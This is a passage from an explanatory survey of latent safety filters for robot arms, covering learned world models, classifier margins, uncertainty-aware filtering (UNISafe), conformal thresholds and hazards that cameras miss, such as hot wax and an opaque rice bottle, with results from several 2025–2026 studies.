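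Even when the condition holds, the theorem only guarantees that the system avoids failures it can infer. A robot that cannot recognise pain would never register a failure while it was hurting her. The medicine row doesn't have this gap, because the record of doses is the evidence of failure.

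## An open bag of sweets: learning failure from images

To stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, a designer needs a state, a failure set and a model of the dynamics. The state would have to include the shape of the soft bag and the position of every sweet inside it, which the cameras cannot see. The failure set would need a formula that separates a sweet in the mouth of the bag from one that has fallen out. The dynamics would have to predict how the gripper, the bag, the sweets and the table push on each other. Nakamura and colleagues think both the failure set and the dynamics would be extremely difficult to design even if the designer knew the true state, and they consider existing simulators inadequate for such problems.

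But anyone can tell from a picture whether there are sweets on the table. The Latent Safety Filters method needs only such yes-or-no labels and recordings of the robot in motion. It learns a state, its dynamics and a margin function from them, then uses these in place of the hand-written ones to solve the safety equation.

### A state learned from recordings

A world model has two main parts. The encoder compresses an observation, here camera images and the position of the robot's arm, into a list of numbers z called the latent state. The transition model takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state z′. This stage of training needs no human labels because each recording already contains the next observation. The training program compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of that observation and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Nobody assigns meanings to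 the numbers in z, so there may be no single number for the tilt of the bag.

For the bag task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of a Franka Research 3 arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, an operator picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and the operator spilled sweets while picking it up in the other 150. Two cameras, one on the wrist, took 15 images a second. DINOv2, a vision network already trained on other images, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. That makes about 98,000 numbers per camera, while exact methods can handle about six. The researchers left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the transition model, which predicts the next patch descriptions from the last three sets and the robot's actions.

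The world model needs the 150 spills as examples because the filter can only protect against outcomes that the model can predict.

### From labels to a filter

The lead author went through the trajectories by hand and marked the frame at which a failure began. Every earlier frame counted as safe and every later one as a failure. This took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per trajectory. The labels train a classifier ℓ, a small neural network that turns a latent state into one number. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

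L = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)),

where δ is a positive constant. Suppose δ is 0.75. A safe image with a score of 0.9 adds nothing to the loss, and a safe image with a score of 0.2 adds 0.55. A failed image with a score of 0.2 is on the wrong side of zero and adds 0.95. If δ were zero, a classifier that returned zero for every image would have a perfect loss, which is why the constant is there.

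The trained classifier then serves as the margin function. The sign of its output means the same as before, but the magnitude does not. A signed distance shrinks steadily as a robot approaches an obstacle, while a classifier can return nearly the same score for a bag at rest and a bag about to spill.

The discounted safety equation keeps its form, but the classifier replaces the hand-written margin, and the value of the next state becomes an average over the possible next latent states predicted by the world model. The bag's model makes only one prediction, so it needs no averaging. Discounting does little harm at γ = 0.9999. In the earlier example of a long chain of doomed states, a doomed bag would count as safe only if the spill were about 18,000 steps away, or 20 minutes at 15 decisions a second.

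Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution without moving the robot. The program encodes a recorded image, tries out actions in the world model and learns from the imagined results. It has to start from a real image because an arbitrary list of numbers may not correspond to anything the cameras could see. In one of the experiments, Nakamura and colleagues stopped every imagined run after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the recordings. One network learns V. Another learns the safest action in each latent state and becomes the fallback policy, so nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a bag.

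At runtime, the world model predicts the latent state z′ that a proposed action would lead to, and the filter accepts the action if the value V(z′) is greater than a threshold ε. In theory ε should be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real arm and 0.4 on a simulated one to allow for numerical errors and delays.

### A car with a known answer

Nobody can compute the true unsafe set of a bag of sweets, so the first experiment was a collision problem simple enough to solve exactly. A simulated car moves at 1 m/s, can go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The world model learned from 2,000 trajectories of random driving and received only an overhead image and the car's heading. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues trained a second filter with the same learning method but gave it the true position,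 dynamics and margin function. They checked both filters against an exact solution on a grid.

The image-based monitor had an F1 score of 0.984, and the one with the true state had 0.987. (F1 combines the two kinds of error into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.) The scores were close, but in this test the image-based monitor made fewer dangerous errors and was more often overcautious. It classified 0.3% of all states as safe when they were unsafe, compared with 1.1% for the other monitor, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were safe, compared with 0.8%.

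A filter needs a fallback policy as well as a monitor. The image-based fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states in which the exact controller could avoid it. The policy with access to the true state did so from 246.

Nakamura and colleagues then removed every right turn from the training data. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, because the world model had no examples of right turns. This made the filter too cautious, since the missing data showed something the robot could do. Missing data about a hazard would make the filter too permissive, because a model trained without examples of spills cannot predict them.

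### Blocks that may tilt but not fall

In the second experiment, a simulated arm has to lift a green block from a narrow gap between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither falls over.

One recorded sequence shows the difference between the failure set and the unsafe set. The arm knocks the red blocks hard. The value function turns negative at step 14, when the blocks start to tip, and they have fallen by step 28. Of the frames Nakamura and colleagues show, the classifier marks only the last as a failure.

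The task policy had already been trained with a penalty for knocking the blocks over, but it often did so anyway. Nakamura and colleagues ran it from 50 random starts, alone and with each of two kinds of filter. The baseline filter, SQRL, comes from constrained reinforcement learning. It uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation and rejects actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

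| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of failures from 18 to 10. The stricter version of SQRL had almost the same number, 11, but left 35 of the 50 lifts unfinished, so the latent filter's advantage over it is in finishing the task. Ten failures in 50 is still a lot. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe actions to a world model that sometimes mispredicts what an action will do.

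### Fifteen runs with the real bag

A human operator was the first to try the real filter, steering the arm by remote control. When the operator held the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the pull and the sweets stayed in. When the operator moved the bag from side to side with the same grip, the filter slowed the motion but allowed it. The filter did not intervene when the operator held the bag by its open end.

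Nakamura and colleagues then applied the same filter, without retraining it, to two policies that had learned from human demonstrations. One had learned from 100 careful lifts, and the other from 100 lifts by the closed end with a hidden seal keeping the sweets in. The second policy had therefore learned a dangerous way to lift the bag without ever seeing sweets fall out. Each policy made 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without it, and a single lost sweet counted as a spill.

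The badly taught policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a fall of 63.6%. (The paper prints the rates as 73.4% and 26.4%, but the counts give 73.3% and 26.7%.) If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred. The spills also got smaller. Without the filter, the policy often lost around 85% of the bag. With it, three of the four spills were a single sweet and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The carefully taught policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

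On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues say the robot lost single sweets because it could not see where the sweets lay inside the bag. They also show a more serious spill, in which neither camera could see the opening.

The final test replayed a motion known to cause a spill, using bags that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple bags of the same brand, Skittles, and from a red one on a black cloth. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, although with the classic ones it started to intervene before the spill but did not prevent it. The M&M's bags are stiffer and their contents differ in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision network recognises all of these as bags of sweets, but the transition model still predicts the motion of the one bag it has learned.

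### Safe in whose world?

The classical calculation gives a guarantee that holds if the model is right. Nakamura and colleagues promise less. If the learning program solved the latent equation perfectly, the robot would "try its hardest to avoid failure in its representation of the world", and that representation depends on the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In practice the solution is imperfect. Errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can add up, and Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal assurances.

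A robot's world model can predict its latent state perfectly and still be arbitrarily unsafe if the encoder discards information that safety depends on. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system that has two quantities, x and y, of which the encoder keeps only x. The physical safety margin is 1 − x − y. While the robot does nothing, x stays at zero and y grows at a rate equal to its own size. If y starts at exactly zero, the margin stays at 1. If y starts at 0.01, the margin is negative after 4.6 seconds. In both cases the latent state stays at zero and the world model predicts it without error, so no monitor that relies only on latent states and actions can tell the two cases apart.

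They also prove that a suitable latent barrier function gives a guarantee about the physical system if the quantities that the encoder discards die away instead of growing. The physical margin can then fall below the latent one by at most a fixed amount, which covers the world model's errors and the variation in safety among physical states that share a latent state. A designer can build this amount into the filter, provided the robot can still satisfy the stricter barrier.

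An encoder can lose information about a hazard that is clearly visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a block visible in the camera images. They compared three ways to use the safety labels, and used held-out examples to set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

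| Where the labels enter | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Joint training with the world model | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the finished world model classified both scenes in every pair the same way. With the separate encoder, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs. The planner reached 72% of its goals both with the third design and without any filter.

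The filter for the real bag uses the first design, and the filter for the simulated blocks uses the second. They may not share the fault, because Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, and DINOv2 keeps a detailed description of every part of the image. But a low overall rate of accepted hazards can hide a much higher rate for one kind of hazard, as it did in the maze, where the low rate for walls offset the high rate for the block.

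### Average futures and wrong ones

The average in the latent equation can also make an unsafe action look safe. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of leading to a state with value 0.8 and a 30% chance of leading to one with value −0.8. The average is 0.32, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 approves an action that makes failure unavoidable three times in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could replace the average with the worst of several samples. A model that makes a single prediction has the same problem if it learns by minimising squared error, as the bag model does, because its prediction is itself an average of the possible outcomes.

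Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, bring back the opponent from the classical game and let it shift the world model's prediction in the most harmful direction, within limits calibrated on recorded motion so that the imagined future remains plausible. In their simulation, an arm tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight and friction vary, and the robot does not know them. Over 2,000 runs with one task policy, the failure rate was 54% without a filter, 54% with the averaging filter, and 19% with the new one. When the physics was fixed, the averaging filter reduced failures from 56% to 39%, and the new filter reduced them to 18%. On a real arm that slides a fried egg onto a plate, the new method reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

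A different research group, at Stanford, tested the original filter when the world model was plainly wrong (Cao and Bansal, 2026, *When World Models Lie*). They simulated a car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as it ever did in training. The filter intervened too late, and the car hit the obstacle. They also had a real arm throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. In replays that resembled the training data, the filter rescued many of the throws that would have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter prevented hardly any failures.

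Cao and Bansal's remedy is to measure the error in each prediction using the next image, which the robot receives anyway. Their filter takes the lowest value within some distance of the predicted latent state, and increases that distance when recent errors have been large. It kept a high rescue rate when the tomato was jerked, and it steered the car away in time. However, it still reacts to errors after they happen, and Cao and Bansal offer no formal guarantee of safety.

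### Correcting a movement instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to its fallback can keep the sweets from spilling by never letting the robot lift the bag. Control barrier functions are meant to correct the robot more gently. An exact safety value function can serve as a control barrier function, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that the learned value function could not, for two reasons.

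One is the classifier. It returns a high score for almost every safe state and then drops abruptly at the edge of the failure set. A value function built on it has the same shape, so far from the edge all actions look about equally good, and the filter has no basis for choosing among them until the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues support this with a theorem about the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope a function has anywhere. If L_ℓ is the constant of the margin function, L_V that of the value function and L_f that of the dynamics, then

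L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ L_f) },

as long as γ L_f < 1. Under that condition, a gentle margin function guarantees a fairly gentle value function. The theorem does not prove the reverse, that a steep margin always spoils the value function. The condition is also demanding. With γ = 0.995, the value they used on the bag, L_f has to be below about 1.005, so two nearby states may hardly move apart in one step. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that latent dynamics may not satisfy this, particularly when the robot touches things. They treat the theorem as a motivation for smoothing the margin.

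The second reason is that the value function had learned from imagined runs of the fallback policy, which might never grasp the bag. A barrier filter has to compare actions close to the one the task policy proposes, such as dragging the bag along the table, and the training data included very few of those.

The changes follow from the diagnosis:

- A gradient penalty makes the margin function slope gently. Training picks points on the line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and adds to the loss when the slope there differs from a small target. It needs no labels beyond the original yes or no.
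- Half of the imagined runs now use the task policy's actions and half use the fallback's.

At runtime, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a*) − ε),

where Q(z, a) is the learned safety value of taking action a in latent state z, a* is the fallback's action and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If the fallback's action has a value of 0.65, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.85, any action with a value of at least 0.56 is allowed. Because Q scores an action directly, without a run of the world model, the filter can compare 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

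In a simulated car test, the gradient penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin between two steps by 86%. The new filter's average correction was 45% smaller than that of a switching filter with the same value function. This is partly because smoothing had made the switching filter's corrections larger. Against the switching filter with the old margin function, the reduction is about 27%. Without the penalty, the barrier rule reduced corrections by only 13%. The car avoided collisions in all 100 runs with the new filter, compared with 41 without a filter.

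On the real bag, each filter guarded a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, no gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In the top three rows, the robot lifted the bag safely in 23 of 60 trials. The switching filter turned every spill into a stall. With the new filter, the robot succeeded in 48 trials because the filter guided it from a bad grasp to a good one. Neither filter had any spills, so the new one improved only the number of finished tasks. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%, and this method has no formal guarantee.

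The mixed training data mattered too. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a barrier filter trained only on the fallback's actions moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. But training on mixed data means the filter is no longer independent of the task, because its value function learns partly from the policy it will guard. The switching filter, by contrast, had protected a human operator and two different policies without retraining.

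## A block tower: treating the model's ignorance as a hazard

The filter for the bag of sweets could learn to predict spills because its training data contained 150 of them. But in Jenga, players pull wooden blocks out of a tower and place them on top, and the tower can collapse in more ways than anyone could record. For *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) recorded 720 trajectories of a robot arm at a tower: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 of random movement without contact. These trajectories do not include most of the ways the tower can fall.

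A world model makes predictions even for situations absent from its training data, and those predictions can wrongly show a safe outcome. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car and two danger zones, one of which the car never enters in the training data. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives into that zone, the next images show the car in a safe place elsewhere. The safety value function learns from such predictions, so it rates the drive into the zone as safe. It can miss known hazards in the same way if the route to them passes through states that the data do not cover.

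The UNISafe method treats a prediction as a failure in its own right when the model had too little data to support it. The robot then avoids actions that lead to such predictions, just as it avoids actions that would collapse the tower.

### Several predictors instead of one

To find these predictions, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The tower's ensemble has five networks and the car's has ten. The networks in each ensemble learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings. Training makes their predictions more alike where there are plenty of recordings, but the predictions still depend on the random start where there are none, so they differ. The size of the difference estimates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data could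 reduce.

UNISafe measures the uncertainty of a step, meaning a state together with an action, because checking whether the predicted state looks unusual would not be enough. In the car example, the predicted state is an ordinary safe position, and only the step that led there is wrong.

The outcome of a step can also be random, as when the same pull sometimes frees a block and sometimes jams it. More data would not remove this randomness, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Each network therefore predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, and UNISafe compares the curves by their Jensen-Rényi divergence:

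D(z, a) = H(average of all the curves) − average of H(each curve).

H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total spread. The second is the spread within the individual networks' predictions, so the difference is the spread due to disagreement among the networks.

For two networks that predict a single number, such as the position of a block, the version of H that Seo and colleagues use gives

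D = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)),

where Δ is the distance between the two means and σ is the standard deviation of both curves. If both networks predict the same position, give or take 5 cm, D is zero, although neither can say where the block will end up. If the means are 2 cm apart and σ is 2 cm, D is 0.12. With the same means and a σ of 0.5 cm, D is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, because each network is now confident of a different answer. A simpler measure, the variance of the means, would be the same in the last two cases.

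### Adding uncertainty to the state

UNISafe extends the latent state z by the uncertainty u of the step that led to it. The margin function becomes

ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u is above ε. The failure set is therefore the union of the known failures and the predictions that are too uncertain to trust. Seo and colleagues call the second group out-of-distribution failures, because the predictions concern situations unlike the training data.

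The safety equation stays the same. The value of a state is the lowest margin on the way, so the car's step into the unseen zone makes the value negative, and the imaginary jump to a safe place can no longer raise it. A state also counts as unsafe if every course of action from it leads to an uncertain step, as with the bag that was already tipping. An ordinary novelty detector raises an alarm once the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, while UNISafe also learns a fallback policy that turns the robot back before it gets there.

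If even the fallback's action has an uncertainty above ε, Seo and colleagues have the robot halt and ask for human help.

### What the threshold guarantees

If ε is too low, ordinary movements count as failures and the robot gets little done, but if ε is too high, the filter accepts predictions it should reject. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to keep one kind of error below a chosen rate.

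Suppose there are 99 held-out trajectories and the chosen error level is 5%. Each trajectory's score is the 95th percentile of the uncertainty across its steps. The designer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold, since 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. A new trajectory of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold. At least 95% of familiar trajectories will therefore have no more than 5% of their steps flagged as unfamiliar.

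Scoring each trajectory by its highest uncertainty would be stricter and would extend the guarantee to every step. But one noisy value can raise that score, and Seo and colleagues found that the resulting threshold missed too many unfamiliar steps.

For the tower they had only 30 trajectories and chose a level of 10%, so the threshold is the 28th smallest score. With so few trajectories, the true rate of false alarms depends a good deal on which ones are in the sample. By their formula, there is a roughly 1 in 20 chance that it is 20% or more.

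The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not the share of real hazards that the filter misses, because the calibration uses no examples of hazards. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee and never flag anything. In one of the car tests, Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3. The guarantee still held, as it does for any higher threshold, but the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe rose from 5% to 56%. Designers can limit misses instead by calibrating on labelled examples of a hazard, but they have no such examples for unknown hazards.

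The guarantee also depends on new trajectories resembling the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal, who use a similar calibration, point out that the filter itself can violate this condition if its rescue manoeuvres do not appear in the calibration data.

### A car, three blocks and a tower

In that car test, the car failed if it strayed too far to either side, but the world model learned only from 1,000 trajectories in which it never did. UNISafe classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones correctly, and it kept the car safe in 97% of runs. A detector that checked only whether the latent state was unusual classified 44% of the unsafe states as safe and kept the car safe in 64% of runs.

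The test suits UNISafe because the part missing from the data was the dangerous part. In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and Seo and colleagues added varying numbers of random trajectories, some ending in failure, to 1,000 careful ones. They scored the filters by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe states and their accuracy on unsafe states. With 10 random trajectories, the earlier latent safety filter scored 0.79 and UNISafe 0.93. With 500, both scored 0.97, so the uncertainty term no longer made a difference once the data represented the hazard well.

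In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, and each row of the table covers 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Plucked safely | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
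| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The variant in the bottom row does not separate randomness from ignorance. It failed 2 percentage points less often than the standard version, a difference that could be due to chance, and it left 28% of the tasks unfinished. The standard version still failed one time in five, and it overrode the task policy five times as often as the earlier filter did.

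UNISafe made more difference to a task policy that had learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. The earlier filter increased that policy's failures from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe reduced them to 15%, though unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 28%. Seo and colleagues also tried a common alternative, subtracting the uncertainty from the task policy's reward during training. The policy could then accept uncertainty if it made enough progress, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced that to 26%.

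On the real tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had each brought it down. The tower fell again in 41 replays (82%) with the earlier filter and in 4 (8%) with UNISafe. A filter that froze the arm would have scored perfectly on this test. UNISafe instead overrode 19% of the steps, and in a separate trial a person steering the arm remotely could still tilt blocks and pull them out. The blocks were always in the same arrangement. The researchers say the filter can recognise a tower built differently as unfamiliar but cannot reliably protect it.

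### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

UNISafe uses unfamiliarity as a stand-in for danger, and the two can come apart in both directions.

The car with the round obstacle is an example of harmless novelty. The car could avoid the obstacle by driving out of the square area that the recordings covered. This was safe, but the model had no data from outside the square, so UNISafe would have treated leaving it as a failure. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the square. A robot with only cameras could not do this, and someone would have to know in advance which unfamiliar places are harmless.

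Some changes don't trigger the filter. When the researchers changed the colour of the block that the arm was to pull from the tower, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot carried on. Larger visual changes made it halt. But the threshold depends only on how the networks' predictions vary on familiar data, so it doesn't reflect which changes matter.

False alarms can also stop a robot from finishing its work. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they created mismatches between the world model and the camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they compared, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback.

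In their test with a car that speeds up in a slippery zone, the danger looks familiar. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Across the whole map, the uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside it. The car's positions and steering commands were all ordinary and only their results had changed, so the networks all made the same wrong prediction. UNISafe did much better in their test with the jerked tomato, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action. With delayed camera images, it again reacted too weakly.

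Seo and colleagues had acknowledged much of this as a limitation. They write that a prediction can be wrong even where data are plentiful, that their statistical guarantee covers the detector and not the whole robot, and that the ensemble may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty because it is a separate set of networks. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions, which is a lot to assume in a home. Their halting rule is meant for cases where the assumption fails, but it depends on the same uncertainty estimate, so it would not have stopped the car in the slippery zone.

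Another limitation of UNISafe is that it averages over random outcomes. A later filter by Seo and Bajcsy addresses this by having an imaginary opponent pick the worst plausible outcome. In one of their examples, a car's steering randomly reverses. Driving straight is safe, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. But an opponent that could pick any latent state might choose one in which the car turns anyway, which would make driving straight look dangerous. So the filter still detects unfamiliar predictions, but it rules them out as implausible, whereas UNISafe counts them as failures.

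### Why the networks agree on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026) examined the slippery-floor problem more closely in *Nothing to Disagree About*. In their simulation, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and an ensemble of three networks predicts the next image's features, as computed by DINOv2, the vision network that the bag's filter also used. They trained a separate readout to convert the predictions into block positions so they could measure errors in pixels.

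When the floor turned slippery mid-run, the error in the predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while the disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal size. An alarm based on the disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised the disagreement to 1.13 times its normal size, the largest rise among the changes in that test.

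This happened because the networks had learned to ignore the block's earlier motion. They received the last three images, which showed that motion. But when Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the newest, removing all signs of motion, the prediction error changed by at most a few per cent, even on the slippery floor. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it and the friction never varied. The current image and the action were therefore nearly enough to predict the next image, and the networks could do well in training without using earlier motion. If none of them uses the evidence that the floor has changed, that evidence cannot make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help. They would prefer the predictor to estimate the friction from the most recent movement, as some legged robots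 do.

A simpler signal, the difference between the predicted and actual next image features, did double on the slippery floor. Cao and Bansal's own filter relies on this kind of error.

The study covers one task. Its networks copied a published model and were trained for about 5% as many steps, but the test with the copied images gave the same result on the published model itself. UNISafe uses a different kind of world model, which learns its own encoder. Cao and Bansal's car also used that kind, and its uncertainty did not respond to the slippery zone either.

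*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a further problem with the kind of world model that UNISafe uses. Such models predicted 50 steps ahead for simulated walking and balancing figures. From unfamiliar starting points, the disagreement began high and soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted back to situations that were common in the training data, much like the car that jumped to safety. UNISafe is partly protected because it marks a whole run as a failure if any step exceeds the threshold. It would miss an error that builds up over many steps, each below the threshold.

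The strongest evidence for the approach comes from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its false predictions were concentrated where the data were sparse. Three signals predicted these errors without labels. One measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. All three signals also rose whenever a lot was moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the amount of motion. They then collected new data where the signals were high, and 50 trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an environment that was not in its training data.

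These results conflict less than they seem to. Hansen and Wang checked their signals on held-out recordings from the training tasks, where objects moved by the same rules as in training. A gap in such data shows up as an unusual image or action, but a slippery floor changes the rules and can leave the image unchanged.

### Out-of-distribution for the internet

For the tower, "unfamiliar" clearly means unlike the trajectories that Seo and colleagues recorded. But many newer robots run on models trained on text, images and video from across the internet. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to be out-of-distribution "for the internet". They add that ensembles of such large models would take too much computing power, and that roboticists can rarely inspect the training data.

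One answer is to define the term separately for each stage of training. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) calls an input out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under the data of any stage that matters for the task. The M&M's bags on which the filter failed in the previous case fit this definition, since they were probably familiar to the vision network but not to the transition model. With this definition, a designer knows which data to compare an input with, but the data for the first and largest stage are often unavailable.

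Large models may make some kinds of novelty easier to detect. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) found that the internal representations of pretrained language and vision models were enough to recognise unfamiliar inputs, without labels or further training. Detection improved as the representations did, and the choice of detection method mattered less. Video models can also mark their own doubtful predictions. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes one that generated a nonexistent green object in a robot's gripper and marked that part of the image as uncertain. But a detector that relies on appearance cannot detect that a floor has become slippery if it looks the same.

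Sinha and colleagues recommend conformal methods for large models because they can be used without access to the training data. But the methods require held-out examples that resemble the robot's future work. For a household robot, someone would have to record these examples in homes, and the resulting threshold would limit false alarms only in homes like the ones recorded.

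## Hot wax and an opaque bottle: hazards the sensors miss

The filters for the bag of sweets and the block tower relied on cameras, which cannot measure heat or show what is inside an opaque bottle. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, gave a robot arm two tasks in which safety depends on these hidden properties. In the wax task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax overheat. In the rice task, it tilts a bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and must not spill any.

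Each task shows a different fault in a world model. In an estimation gap, the robot's observations do not reveal whether a failure is happening now. A colour camera, for example, cannot reliably show that the wax is too hot. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming. Spilled rice is easy to see, but the camera cannot show beforehand whether the opaque bottle contains rice.

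### Missing is worse than uncertain

Control theorists have long dealt with quantities that a robot cannot measure well. If an engineer includes the wax's temperature in the state, the robot can keep a range of possible temperatures and narrow it with each measurement. If the limit is 72 °C and the estimate is 69 ± 4 °C, a worst-case filter will use 73 °C and make the robot lift the pan. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) builds this kind of allowance for error into a barrier function. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) treats a quantity that may change as an extra state variable, so that the robot can look up the right unsafe set while it runs. Both methods require someone to specify the quantity in advance.

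A world model gets its state from recordings. If temperature leaves no clear trace in them, the latent state may not represent it, and the robot then has neither an estimate of temperature nor an error range. Kim and colleagues call an uncertain quantity in a designed state a "known unknown" and a quantity missing from a learned state an "unknown unknown". Temperature was an unknown unknown only for the model, since the researchers knew that it mattered and used a thermal camera to label the failures.

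### A pan that stays on the hotplate

For training, an operator lifted the pan straight up in 180 recordings made with a colour camera and a thermal camera. A program marked an image as a failure when the wax's average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75, equivalent to 72 °C. Kim and colleagues then trained one filter on a world model that received only colour images, and another on a world model that also received thermal images.

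In the trials, the task policy held the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

The colour-only filter's main problem was that its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was, even though the filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit. When Kim and colleagues had its world model predict 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings, it wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. In one recording, the operator lifts the pan to safety, but the colour-only model still predicts a failure. Because the fallback learns from such predictions, its training probably gave it little incentive to lift the pan.

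A simulation with a known answer reproduced the fault. A vehicle heats up inside a hot disc and cools down outside it, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it has left the disc. The fallback policy trained on colour images stopped the vehicle inside the disc, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. A policy trained on both colour and thermal images accelerated out of the disc. The colour-only policy avoided the failures its classifier could recognise, and the care robot that cannot recognise pain could do no more than that.

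### A bottle that may be full

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues recorded 650 pouring and tilting movements, half of them with an empty bottle. They counted it as a spill if more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. One world model received only colour images, and the other also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

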